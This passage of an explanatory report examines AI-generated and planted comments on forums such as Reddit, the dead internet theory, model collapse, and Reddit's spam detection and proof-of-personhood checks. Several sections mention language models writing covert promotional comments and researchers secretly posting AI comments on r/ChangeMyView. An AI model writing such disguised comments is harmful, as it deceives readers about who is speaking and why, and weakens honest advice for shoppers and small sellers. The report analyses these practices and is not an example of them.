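| Pangram, in The Decoder | LinkedIn | April–June 2026 | Posts over 250 words seen by extension users | 41% fully AI-generated |
| Sun and colleagues | Reddit | July 2024 | Comments of at least 150 characters | 2.45% flagged as AI, or about 1% after correction |
| Sun and colleagues | Medium | October 2024 | Posts of at least 150 characters | 37% flagged as AI |
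| La Cava and colleagues | 51 subreddits | 2022–2024 | Comments of at least 250 tokens | Marginal overall, with monthly peaks of up to 8.5% in single forums |
| Brooks and colleagues | English Wikipedia | 2024 | New articles | Over 5% flagged as AI |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Web | Mid-2025 | Newly published English-language sites | About 35% at least partly AI |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Web | July 2026 | English-language pages, old and new | 10% with signs of AI authorship |
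| Visokay and colleagues | Web | August 2026 | Pages in all languages, old and new | 24% with AI-written or AI-edited text |
| Vijeh | Six knife subreddits | Up to fall 2026 | Brand mentions in buying threads | 5% of accounts wrote 11.3%, against 7.9% by chance; paid share unknown |

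## Is generated content driving people out of online discussion?

People increasingly suspect each other of using AI, and on some platforms they seem to post less than they used to. Researchers haven't shown that the suspicion causes people to post less. The clearest fall in posting after ChatGPT's release was on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, probably because programmers took their questions to the chatbot instead. Requests for advice on Reddit showed no sign of a similar fall up to late 2025.

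The worry is about a self-reinforcing cycle, and each step in it needs its own evidence. As generated comments increased, readers would grow suspicious, and some would post less or move to private groups. Generated comments would then make up a larger share of what remains, giving the people who stay more reason to be suspicious.

| Step | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
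| Generated comments increase | Repeated counts of the same forums with the same detector show a rising share | The share stays flat after correction for detector error |
| Readers grow suspicious | Trust falls most where generated comments are most common | People are just as suspicious where there are none |
| Suspicious readers post less or move to private groups | Members who happen to see more generated comments later post less than similar members | Both groups post equally, or people leave for other reasons |
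| The generated share rises further | Human comments fall while generated ones hold steady or grow | Newcomers replace those who leave, or moderators remove the generated comments |

The last step has little effect on a forum with few generated comments. Suppose 2 of every 100 comments are generated, roughly the estimate for longer Reddit replies. If half of the human comments disappeared, the generated share would rise only to 2 in 51, or 3.9 percent. If the share started at 30 percent, Pangram's figure for LinkedIn posts of 50 to 250 words, the same loss would raise it to 30 in 65, or 46 percent. Generated comments on Reddit would have to become much more common before the chain could start.

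It is hard to tell how fast AI-generated posts are increasing. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that the detector company GPTZero flagged over 18 percent of the social media posts its AI Vision tool had scanned since mid-July, and 42 percent of those on LinkedIn. Pangram's overall figure for the spring was 13.8 percent, but the two companies used different detectors on posts seen by different people, so the difference doesn't establish growth.

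### The dead internet theory

People often call the end of this chain a "dead internet". The phrase spread from a 2021 post on a small forum, Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe, by a user called IlluminatiPirate. The post first argued that bots and automated content had displaced most human activity online, then made its main claim, that the US government was using AI to deceive the entire world population.

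Many people now use the phrase to mean only the first claim. In 2026 Hal Berghel defended a "leaner" version without the conspiracy. In this version, algorithms and language models produce a lot of online content, people struggle to tell it from human work, and mistrust and misinformation follow.

The evidence doesn't support the conspiracy theory that one government is faking most of the internet. Governments do run some covert campaigns. But investigators have traced such campaigns to many different operators, including an American broadband lobby, a 19-year-old student, a Philippine marketing firm and people linked to the Chinese police. These operators had different aims, and some worked directly against each other.

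The looser version is partly right, because people struggle to recognize short generated comments and some platforms have plenty of them. But the stronger claim that machines write most of what people read online goes beyond the evidence. The highest 2026 estimate for the whole web was that 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited.

Supporters of the theory often instead cite bot traffic, which the internet company Cloudflare puts at around 64 percent of all traffic. But traffic is a poor measure of who is posting, because it includes requests from programs that only read pages. For example, a search engine's program can request a Reddit thread a thousand times without posting a comment.

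Supporters have also cited a 2022 prediction by Timothy Shoup of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies. He said that if the language model GPT-3 "gets loose", AI might generate 99 to 99.9 percent of online content by 2025 to 2030. At the recent pace of about 8 percentage points a year, the share of web pages with AI text would be around 56 percent in August 2030. Growth could speed up, but a page with some AI text may still be mostly human work.

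### What platforms add themselves

Platforms also publish generated comments under their own names. Around the start of 2025, Connor Hayes, a vice president at Meta, said the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do", with profile pictures and posts of their own. The statement drew attention to AI accounts that Meta already had, and the company quickly removed them. Facebook also has an option for its assistant, Meta AI, to reply in groups when a member tags it or when nobody has answered a question within an hour.

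A reply from Meta AI doesn't deceive anyone about who wrote it, and the person asking may welcome it. It could still discourage a member who would have answered later, but there seems to be no public data on whether it does.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in early 2026. Its posts add to the amount of machine-written text online, but agents talking to each other on their own site do not displace people from a skincare forum. Including Moltbook in a count of generated posts would make human discussion look weaker even if nobody had left.

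Reddit's advertising shows that a platform can turn discussion into promotion without generated comments. In June 2025 the company began testing Conversation Summary Add-ons, which place positive content from Reddit users directly below an ad. The carmaker Lucid used the format to show what owners said about its cars. In early tests, people clicked on these ads 19 percent more often than on standard image ads, according to Reddit's own data, reported by PPC Land. Axios' *Reddit expands "community intelligence" ad strategy* (2026) reports that Reddit made a similar format, Redditor Highlights, generally available in June 2026.

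The effect comes from selection. Suppose 1,000 people have commented on a face spray and half of them liked it. Three comments picked at random would all be favorable about one time in eight (0.5³). If software picks only favorable comments, all three are favorable every time. The comments are genuine and unpaid, but the reader sees unanimous praise that a marketer would otherwise need sock puppets to produce.

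Ranking can have the same effect within a thread. If a platform put favorable comments first, most readers would never scroll down to the complaints, even though the platform had deleted none of them.

The distortion is smaller for popular products. If nine comments in ten are favorable, three random ones will all be favorable 73 percent of the time, so the selected comments give a fairer picture. Annie-Mai Hodge, the founder of a marketing company, told MediaCat that Reddit was enabling the 2025 format only for brands that users already viewed very positively. Search Engine Land's *Reddit unveils new AI-powered ad tools built on community conversations* likewise describes Redditor Highlights as open to "eligible brands".

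These are recognizable advertisements, so they aren't covert. They may still give sellers a new reason to plant comments, because fake praise could help a brand qualify and then appear in its advertisement as a real customer's opinion. Another tool, still in testing, combines a brand's website with relevant Reddit conversations to write advertisements in the style of Reddit's long posts, which makes them harder to tell from members' posts at a glance.

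Gizmodo points out that users may find their own posts turned into free advertising. Someone who described a spray to help a stranger may be less willing to help again after seeing the comment under the manufacturer's advertisement. If so, people could withdraw from discussion because of how the platform uses their comments, even if no bot ever posted there.

### What AI tools did to a discussion

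The best experiment on the middle of the chain comes from Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*. In January 2025 they put 680 Americans into groups of five on a mock forum modeled on Reddit. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three topics: cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. The others had one of four tools, all based on GPT-4o:

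- a chat assistant beside the discussion
- suggestions for starting or continuing a conversation
- feedback on draft comments
- ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral

The AI tools made people write more. Comments averaged 28.6 words in groups with the chat assistant, compared with 18.8 in groups without AI. The conversation starters also made participation more equal. Participants who had the chat assistant or the ready-made replies became more inclined to say that AI could make them more likely to join online discussions.

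But comments drew more dislikes whichever tool a group had. Participants in groups with the chat assistant or the conversation starters also found each other's comments less informative and lower in quality.

Participants were much more suspicious of each other in the groups with an AI tool. They believed that 38 to 44 percent of the others had used AI, compared with 13.8 percent in the groups without it. Their suspicion had some basis, since 94 percent of the participants with the chat assistant tried it at least once. But they mostly used it to chat about the topic or check facts, and only 13 to 16 percent of their comments directly overlapped with its text. Everyone in the groups with a tool had it on their own screen, and some of the suspicion probably came from knowing that it was there. A platform that puts an AI button next to every reply box might therefore make members doubt comments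 that people wrote unaided.

The ready-made replies also affected what people said. Each time, the tool offered one reply that agreed, one that disagreed and one that was neutral. Participants chose agreement 49 percent of the time and disagreement 21 percent. Such replies could therefore make a discussion look more unanimous than it is, although people may agree more often than they disagree even without the tool.

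The experiment supports the claim that AI use leads to suspicion, but it couldn't test whether suspicious people leave, because it paid each participant $9.50 to complete a session of about 45 minutes. It also included no covert advertising, and people may react more strongly to a hidden advertisement than to a clumsy comment that isn't selling anything. A better test would let people come and go for several months and randomly vary how many generated comments they saw.

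r/ChangeMyView offers a natural experiment. Its members learned in April 2025 that researchers had secretly posted AI comments there. Anyone with access to old Reddit data could compare how much those members posted before and after with members of similar debate forums.

### Did chatbots take the questions?

People might also stop posting because chatbots answer their questions. This would reduce human discussion even if every remaining comment were genuine. The best evidence for this effect comes from Stack Overflow.

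*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared posting on Stack Overflow with posting on its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by an estimated 16 percent relative to the other sites. A later version of the paper put the fall at 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release.

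The details fit the chatbot explanation better than the suspicion one. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that the largest drops were in posts about the most widely used programming languages, and cites evidence that the remaining questions are more complex and better documented. Chatbots presumably handled routine questions about popular languages best, whereas distrust of the site's answers should have discouraged questions about obscure languages just as much. The typical votes on posts also barely changed, whereas a flood of bad AI answers should have lowered them.

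Results for Reddit are different. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, by Ibrahim and Zaki, collects several earlier estimates and adds a new one.

| Where | Estimated change in posting | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | −25% | Other websites |
| Stack Overflow | −14% | Other activity on Stack Overflow |
| 17 Reddit advice forums | −8.3% | The same forums a year earlier |
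| Reddit developer forums | No decline | The same forums a year earlier |
| 26 Reddit advice forums (new estimate) | +5.1% | 90 Reddit hobby forums in the same months |

The new estimate covers forums such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, where a chatbot could plausibly answer the question. Ibrahim and Zaki compared December 2021 to May 2022 with the same months a year later, just after ChatGPT's release, and used this calculation:

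effect = (change in advice forums) − (change in hobby forums)

The 5.1 percent increase isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, but the margin of error excludes a fall of more than 3.4 percent.

They also repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when any apparent effect must have had another cause. The average for the advice forums was close to zero, as it should be. But six forums for casual curiosity, including r/explainlikeimfive, had already been shrinking by about 18 percent a year relative to the hobby forums. Without that comparison, their 18.3 percent decline after ChatGPT's release would look like a large effect.

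AI-written posts could have hidden a decline in human participation by replacing the posts of people who left. To hide a fall of 8.3 percent, the share of AI posts would have needed to grow by about 5.1 percentage points more in the advice forums than in the hobby forums. The estimated difference was between 2.1 and 3.4 points, depending on which model the researchers used to calibrate their detector. The upper end of the margin of error was 6.5 points, so a hidden decline of that size is unlikely but possible.

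This is good evidence that ChatGPT did not quickly empty Reddit's advice forums, but much weaker evidence about the replacement chain. If suspicion had reduced posting by 10 percent in both the advice and hobby forums, the two changes would have canceled out, giving an estimated effect of zero. Ibrahim and Zaki also counted posts, not posters, so they couldn't tell whether a shrinking group of regulars was posting more.

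Suspicion that posts are AI-generated should affect emotional support forums more than others, because earlier research found that words of comfort seem less helpful to people who learn that an AI wrote them. Before ChatGPT's release, the 29 support forums in the study grew by an average of about 11 percent a year relative to the hobby forums. That growth stopped after the release, but it had been so uneven before that a year without growth wasn't unusual, so the researchers draw no conclusion from it. Following individual members would show who stopped posting, but the researchers chose not to because it might expose people in forums for grief or abuse.

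A second comparison covers 2024 and 2025, when far more people used chatbots. Posting in the advice forums was 24 percent higher relative to the hobby forums than in 2021 and 2022. However, Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and expanded its AI Overviews that May, and both may have changed how many people found these forums. The advice forums' relative gain peaked in early 2024 and drifted back toward zero during 2025, so the average may hide a more recent decline.

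### Signs of withdrawal in 2026

A large British survey suggests that fewer social media users now post, share or comment. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 49 percent of adult users actively do so, down from 61 percent in 2024. Ofcom, the country's communications regulator, surveyed 7,533 adults in the fall of 2025. It calls the trend only indicative because its methods changed. The share of people exploring new websites fell even more, from 70 to 56 percent, so the new method may have lowered several of the survey's figures.

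The reasons people gave had little to do with bots. In interviews with about 20 long-term participants, some had stopped posting and others preferred temporary posts. In the survey, 49 percent worried that their posts might cause them problems later, up from 43 percent a year earlier. Global Dating Insights' *UK Social Media Users Shift From Social Platforms To Video Apps* reports that Joseph Oxlade, a research manager at Ofcom, blamed short videos, which people watch without commenting.

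Some people seem to be tired of generated content. TechSpot's *AI slop, privacy fears, and endless scrolling* (2026) cites an Incogni survey and lists low-quality AI material among the things making people like the internet less. But Incogni sells a service that removes personal data from the web, so it benefits when people feel uneasy online. People may also dislike AI content without leaving because of it.

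The evidence on private groups is weaker still. DESIblitz reports that the commentator Matt Navarra thinks users are turning to private spaces, which is plausible but only his opinion. Outsiders can't count messages in private chats, and even if they could, they wouldn't know whether people had moved there to avoid bots or for other reasons, such as avoiding employers or relatives.

Reddit has a different problem, which is that it is losing visits from search engines. Its daily users stalled at 130.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). Search visits then fell by an average of more than a million a week in October. Reddit warned that if this continued, its daily users could fall by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals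 Fall Further* (2026). A 12 percent fall would be about 16 million people.

Most of the missing visitors probably came to read threads rather than write in them, so their absence wouldn't reduce discussion immediately, though it could over time because some readers eventually join in. Google's AI Overviews may be keeping them away by answering their questions without a visit to Reddit. But an earlier study that Ibrahim and Zaki cite found that AI Overviews raised comments in the affected Reddit communities by 12 percent, with no detectable change in posts, so fewer visits from Google don't necessarily mean less conversation.

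Planted or automated content shuts people out most directly when whoever runs the forum responds by restricting discussion. For example, r/biohackers banned new posts about peptides, and the ban applied to sincere members regardless of how much they trusted the replies.

Digg, a link-sharing site that was popular before Reddit, reopened to the public in January 2026 and closed two months later, blaming an "unprecedented bot problem" among other things. New sites are especially vulnerable to bots because a few thousand of them, hardly noticeable on Reddit, can outnumber a new site's human members. Digg returned in May as an AI news aggregator.

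## What is human-written discussion worth once some of it is fake?

A comment that recommends a face spray is useful only if people are more likely to write it about a good spray than about a bad one. Marketers plant comments either way, so a recommendation becomes weaker evidence of a good spray as the planted share grows. Simple probability shows how much weaker it becomes.

### What one recommendation tells a reader

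Suppose that genuine users recommend a good spray 60 percent of the time and a bad one 20 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they make a recommendation three times as likely for a good spray as for a bad one, so it favors "good" by 3 to 1. Now suppose that a fraction *f* of comments is planted and always recommends the spray. The ratio becomes

(*f* + 0.6(1 − *f*)) / (*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*)).

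The top line is the chance that a comment about a good spray recommends it, and the bottom line is the same chance for a bad spray. The third column below applies to a reader who first thought the spray was equally likely to be good or bad.

| Planted share | One recommendation favors "good" by | Chance that the spray is good | Recommendations worth one honest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 to 1 | 75% | 1 |
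| 5% | 2.6 to 1 | 72% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 1.9 to 1 | 65% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.3 to 1 | 57% | 3.8 |

Planted recommendations do little harm when they make up 5 percent of the total, which is about the rough upper limit in Pangram's data for AI-written plants among longer replies in Reddit's commercial discussions. When they make up 50 percent, a reader needs almost four recommendations to learn as much as she could from one honest customer.

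Fake praise doesn't make a critical comment less informative. In this example, every planted comment recommends the spray, while genuine users don't recommend it 40 percent of the time if it is good and 80 percent of the time if it is bad. A comment that doesn't recommend the spray is therefore twice as likely if the spray is bad, whatever share of comments is planted. This stops being true if competitors plant complaints, as some may have done in Apple's App Store.

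### Why ten comments can count as one

If one honest recommendation favors "good" by 3 to 1, ten from different strangers favor it by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. Multiplying the ratios works only if the comments are independent. If one person runs all ten accounts, the other nine comments add no evidence, because they were certain to follow the first. A reader who knew that one person ran the accounts, but not whether that person was a marketer or an eager customer, would have only as much evidence as a single comment provides.

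Readers usually don't know whether they are looking at ten people or one. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an operator wrote all ten comments and a 99 percent chance that ten genuine users did. Ten genuine users would all recommend a good spray only 0.6 percent of the time (0.6¹⁰), and almost never a bad one. The operator's ten accounts always recommend it. The ratio is then about

(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.006) / 0.01 = 1.6.

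Even a small suspicion of a campaign therefore makes ten unanimous recommendations weaker evidence than one honest comment. A thread with seven recommendations and three complaints would be much stronger evidence, at about 270 to 1, because this operator never posts complaints. A cleverer operator would also have the language model write a few comments from unconvinced customers.

The calculation assumes that good and bad products attract the same share of planted comments. If only sellers of bad sprays planted comments, and half of the comments about their sprays were planted, 60 percent of the comments about any spray would recommend it, whether it was good or bad. A recommendation would then not help the reader judge a spray, and with any more planting it would be a sign that the spray was bad. But makers of good products also have reasons to advertise, and nobody has measured which group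 plants more.

The calculation also leaves out everything about a comment except its verdict, though a reader can look at the account's history or notice that the writer has the same skin problem. And genuine commenters aren't a random sample of customers, since people with strong feelings are probably more likely to post.

### Lemons and small brands

The used car example of adverse selection comes from the economist George Akerlof, who described it in 1970 and called a bad car a "lemon". Suppose half the cars are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half are worth $4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $7,000, so an owner who wants at least $8,000 for a good car keeps it. With only bad cars left for sale, the price falls to $4,000. The good cars go unsold even though buyers would have paid what their owners wanted if they could identify them.

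When forum readers suspect that some comments are planted, they trust every recommendation less, and by the same amount. This hurts unknown brands most. A shopper might buy a spray only if she thinks it has at least an 80 percent chance of being good. A famous brand may already meet that standard because she has seen it in shops and in independent tests. An unknown brand that starts at 50 percent needs two recommendations if all comments are honest, but five if half of them are planted.

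An honest seller with only two genuine fans would be three comments short. According to Novaknown, one vendor sells custom comments "posted from aged accounts" for 20 cents each, so the seller could buy the missing three for 60 cents. Readers protect themselves from planted comments by discounting all comments, but this also gives honest sellers a reason to buy planted ones.

Skincare subreddits used to turn little-known brands into cult favorites. Maya Adivi, the r/SkincareAddiction moderator who has become warier of small brands, told The Verge that moderators have had to clamp down so much that she wonders whether a new brand could still take off that way. People who plant fake comments may lose little, since they can move on to another product name, but an honest new brand loses one of the few places where strangers would have recommended it without being paid.

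The comparison with used cars has limits. The owner of a good car loses money by selling too cheaply, but someone who describes a spray to help a stranger was never paid, so she loses less when readers doubt her. She may keep writing as long as she enjoys it. So the market for advice doesn't have to collapse, even if some people leave public forums.

Akerlof also described remedies, including guarantees and brand names, which give a seller something to lose. A refund guarantee works for a small company as well as a large one, but reliance on brand names favors companies that are already well known.

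### What Reddit earns from conversation

Reddit's revenue was $894.96 million in the third quarter of 2026 and about $3.09 billion over the last four quarters, according to Rijo. Advertising brought in $847 million of the quarterly total, or nearly 95 percent. The remaining $48 million was "other revenue", which PPC Land describes as mainly data licensing.

Google reportedly pays $60 million a year to license Reddit's posts, about 2 percent of Reddit's annual revenue. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) puts the Google and OpenAI deals together at "hundreds of millions of dollars" but gives no separate price for OpenAI's. That must be a total over several years, because all of Reddit's non-advertising revenue is currently less than $200 million a year. Investors still care a great deal about licensing. Reddit's shares fell 21 percent on July 31, the day after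 it reported 61 percent revenue growth but announced no new licenses.

Reddit promotes itself to both advertisers and AI developers as a place where the users are real people. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, has called Reddit "the antidote to an automated web", according to PYMNTS's *Reddit CEO Pushes Back Against AI-Powered Search Results* (2026). Novaknown argues that this creates a conflict of interest, because Reddit earns money from the conversation whether it is real or fake. A planted question that draws forty sincere replies gives people more to read, so Reddit can show them more advertisements.

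Strict checks could also drive away genuine members, especially those who value anonymity. Rijo reports that people who log in and use the app account for more than 80 percent of what Reddit earns from its audience. If advertising revenue fell in proportion, losing about 7 percent of these users would cost Reddit as much as it earns from licensing. Nobody outside the company knows how many would leave if they had to prove they were human, and it could be far fewer than 7 percent. Still, the risk might make Reddit hesitate to check everyone just to make its data more valuable to AI companies. At present it asks for proof only from accounts it already suspects.

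Other incentives push Reddit toward enforcement. A company that plants comments gets for almost nothing what Reddit would like to sell it as a promoted post. The number of advertisers on Reddit grew by 70 percent in a year, mostly because of midsize marketers, some of which might presumably otherwise hire a firm to plant comments. Reddit would also lose its main selling point if readers stopped believing the comments. But strict checks would reduce user numbers by the next quarter, whereas trust may take years to erode.

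Novaknown goes too far when it concludes that a "significant share" of what people read on Reddit probably comes from accounts that aren't who they claim to be. Its evidence is that accounts and votes are cheap and that the Zurich researchers' accounts posted for four months. This shows that planting comments is easy, but not how common it is.

The people who write the comments get none of Google's money, and the moderators who remove planted comments are also unpaid. Shills are the people most likely to be paid for a recommendation. If Reddit divided the $60 million equally among its 130 million daily users, each would receive about 46 cents a year. Active writers would get more if Reddit left out people who only read, but a language model can write a thousand comments for 25 cents, so even a tiny fee per comment would attract generated ones.

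Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* suggests that Reddit may even give up the Google license to stop Google from turning discussions into answers that people read without visiting Reddit. Insider Monkey is an investor site, and Bell (2026), in *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*, treats the possibility as rumor. It is believable, though, because Reddit depends far more on visitors than on licensing fees.

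### What human text is worth to AI developers

AI developers use forum posts to train models and to answer questions through search. One planted comment can affect a search-based answer within days. For training, the greater worry is how learning from text that earlier models wrote affects new models.

Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known account of this problem, model collapse, in 2024. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes it as performance that gets worse with each round of training until the model is useless. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over those rounds: a finite sample misses rare cases, the model can't represent everything in the data, and the training procedure doesn't find the best version of the model.

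A small example shows how the first kind of error works. Imagine 100 human comments about a spray, one of which mentions that it stings. A very simple model learns how often each opinion appears and generates 100 new comments, each with an independent 1 percent chance of mentioning stinging. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the next model learns only from the new comments, a lost warning can never come back. If this process repeats indefinitely, there is a 99 percent chance that the warning disappears and a 1 percent chance that every comment ends up saying the spray stings.

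Larger samples only delay this. For data that follow a bell curve, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that after *T* rounds of full replacement, the expected distance from the original distribution is at least

1 − exp(−*T*²*d* / (128π*n*)),

where *d* is roughly the number of independent features in the data and *n* is the size of the smallest training sample. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they don't overlap at all. With ten times as many samples as features, the minimum is about 0.02 after ten rounds and 0.46 after fifty.

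Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave the main reply to the fear of collapse in 2024, arguing that models can keep learning from real data if developers add generated text to it instead of replacing it. In the spray example, the first 100 generated comments would make up half of the pool, the next 100 a third, and the next a quarter. The random error that each batch adds, measured as variance, is proportional to the square of that share. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.65, compared with 1 for a batch that replaces the whole pool, so even endless rounds of accumulation add less random error than a single round of replacement. The original warning also stays in the pool, where a later model can pick it up.

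Newer work keeps the distinction between replacement and accumulation but adds conditions. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites Barzilai and Shamir's 2025 result that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical assumptions. Stability also depends on how good the first model was and how much real data remains.

Researchers agree less on how much real data is enough. According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, even 1 percent makes a qualitative difference. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), however, errors kept building up when 10 percent of each round's data was fresh. Diffusion models, which mostly generate images, work differently from language models, so the second result may not carry over to text. Both findings could also be right, because a little real data might stop errors from growing forever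 but still leave them large.

The answer also depends on how collapse is defined. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a useful model could count as collapsed even if it was better than its predecessor. A developer who has run out of human text may care more about whether adding generated text improves the model.

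Keeping old comments as new ones arrive doesn't solve the problem of planted comments, because planted comments all err in the same direction. Suppose marketers plant praise in 30 percent of every new batch in the spray example. Even if nobody deletes the old comments, the expected share that mention stinging falls from 1 percent to about 0.55 percent after nine batches, and it keeps falling. New comments from real customers would slow or stop the decline, which is one reason fresh human discussion is worth more to a developer than an old archive. An archive from before ChatGPT contains little AI text, but it has no comments about a spray that went on sale last month.

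Research on model collapse usually treats human-written text as good training data. That works for grammar and general knowledge, but not for product advice, because paid shills write comments too. For product advice, a developer needs to know whether the writer used the product and who, if anyone, paid for the comment, which is harder to certify than human authorship.

Developers who collect text from the open web often can't certify even that. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the remedies for collapse assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the text, or has labels to check it against. A site that could reliably separate its human comments from generated ones would therefore have something valuable to sell. According to notes by Dolphin Research, Reddit told investors that it removes anything it deems bot content before sharing its data. Reddit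 can only remove the bot content it recognizes.

Language models have so far kept improving as AI text has spread online, so the most alarming version of model collapse looks unlikely. It assumes that AI text fully replaces human text in training data, which developers have strong reasons to avoid and can help prevent by choosing and filtering what they train on.

### Whether readers want a human

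Huffman says people "don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit", Bell reports. The habit of adding "reddit" to Google searches supports him, and so does Dan, the r/loseit moderator, who told The Verge he wants the forum to be "human to human" because that is why he originally liked it. But Reddit's falling search traffic suggests that many people are content with a summary when it saves them a click. They may still want the answer to draw on a person's experience, even if they don't care about reading it in that person's own words.

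People seem to prefer human writing most when hearing from a person is part of what they want, as when they seek comfort on a support forum. Someone looking up how to reset a router has less reason to care who wrote the steps, because she can try them.

Reddit's revenue doesn't show whether people would pay extra for comments known to be human. Advertisers pay mostly to reach people, and a license fee covers a huge, searchable archive as well as its human origin. A better test would offer readers the same advice with and without proof that a real customer wrote it, and measure how much more they would pay for the proof.

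A case from music suggests that people can care about fake enthusiasm even when the product is real. In spring 2026, reports circulated that a marketing agency was behind some of the social media excitement about the indie rock band Geese. The Verge describes fans who felt betrayed and wondered whether their own enjoyment of the music was artificial too. Matty Monroe, the r/indieheads moderator, found that reaction understandable but pointed out that bots can't fill a stadium for a sold-out tour.

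## What are platforms and moderators doing about it?

Reddit uses software to remove suspected spam, asks suspicious accounts to show that a person controls them, and leaves many other decisions to volunteer moderators. These measures probably make planting comments more expensive, but there is no public data on how many planted comments still get through. The measures also inconvenience genuine members, including newcomers whose posts disappear and customers who can't name a brand without waiting for a moderator's approval.

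### Reddit's automated detection

In July 2026 Reddit announced that it had added language models to its spam detection. Reddit says it checks signals as soon as somebody creates an account, to stop suspicious people before they post. Language models then check those who get through for "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior and artificial hype" that older systems missed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*).

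Reddit won't name the signals it uses to detect spam because spammers could use the list to avoid detection, spokesperson Jared Nelson told The Verge. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) describes a 2021 leak that gives a rough idea of an older system. An app accidentally displayed some of Reddit's internal notes on removed comments, including the account's age and karma, the number of reports against it, and details of its internet connection. A genuine newcomer who posts something unpopular can look much like a spammer by these measures.

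Reddit says it now catches about 25,000 spam posts and comments and blocks 23 million spam views a day. If both figures cover the same material, each item would have had an average of about 920 views. Nobody saw the blocked posts, so the 23 million must be an estimate. However, Hutchinson describes that figure as the amount of spam Reddit is dealing with, which could include views that did happen.

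Neither number shows how much spam Reddit misses. Catching 25,000 items a day would be a success rate of 83 percent if spammers post 30,000, but 10 percent if they post 250,000. A rise in removals could mean better detection or more spam.

Reddit also reports that members' exposure to spam fell by 20 percent. Hutchinson describes this as a change over a year, while InternetUA's *Reddit почав воювати зі ШІ його ж зброєю* (2026) compares the first quarter of 2026 with the previous quarter. Reddit can count only the spam it eventually recognizes. Suppose members see 100 planted comments and Reddit later identifies 50. If marketers then write comments that are harder to detect and Reddit identifies only 40 out of 100, measured exposure falls by 20 percent even though members still see 100.

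Reddit could estimate how many planted comments it misses by using a method that biologists use to count fish. Its detection software would flag comments in a sample of threads without removing them, and moderators would search the same threads independently. Suppose the software finds 60 planted comments, the moderators find 40, and 24 are on both lists. The software found 24 of the moderators' 40, or 60 percent. If it finds the same share of all planted comments, there are 60 / 0.6 = 100, of which the two searches together found 76. The true number would probably be higher, because both searches would miss a comment that reads exactly like a customer's. Reddit could also pay testers to plant comments and see how many survive, as the NATO-affiliated team in Riga did with fake engagement on other platforms.

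### Asking for proof of a person

In March 2026 Reddit announced that it would ask some accounts to confirm that a person controls them. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that signs of automation trigger the request and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said such requests would be "rare", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Automated accounts that Reddit permits now carry an "App" label so that readers know they are dealing with software, but someone running covert advertisements has no reason to register for the label.

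The first checks use passkeys and Face ID. A passkey is a secret key on the user's phone or computer, with a matching public key that the website holds. The website sends a random number, the user unlocks the device with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number with the secret key. The website checks the signature with the public key and doesn't receive the face scan. A valid signature is good evidence that somebody unlocked the device, but it doesn't show whether the same person has unlocked it for twenty other accounts.

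Novaknown objects that Reddit asks users to prove they are human only when it already suspects a bot. An account with an ordinary history that posts one planted comment a week may never be asked. Trap Plan's staff, who posted as fans of a robot game, would have passed the check because they were real people. Reddit has no sitewide ban on AI text, so a verified person can post it as often as they like unless a forum forbids it.

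### How a credential can leave out the name

Proof of personhood is a way for an account to show that a real person is behind it, ideally without revealing who. Stronger versions also prevent one person from posing as many. They separate the organization that checks people from the websites where those people post. One common design works like this:

1. The user's phone generates a secret number, *s*, and keeps it.
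2. An issuer checks that the user is a person who hasn't registered before, for example by scanning an iris or reading a passport. The phone sends the issuer *C* = hash(*s*), which the issuer adds to a public list. A hash is a calculation that nobody can practically reverse, so *C* doesn't reveal *s*.
3. When the user joins Reddit, the phone computes *N* = hash(*s*, "Reddit"). It sends *N* with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the same secret produced both *N* and some entry on the list, without revealing which entry.
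4. Reddit checks the proof and refuses the account if another one already uses *N*.

Reddit receives *N* without the user's name. The issuer may know the name, but it can't recognize *N*. Another website would receive a different code, so the two sites couldn't use their codes to link the user's accounts. Reddit could also allow each person three accounts by adding a 1, 2 or 3 to the calculation, so someone could keep a separate account for medical questions.

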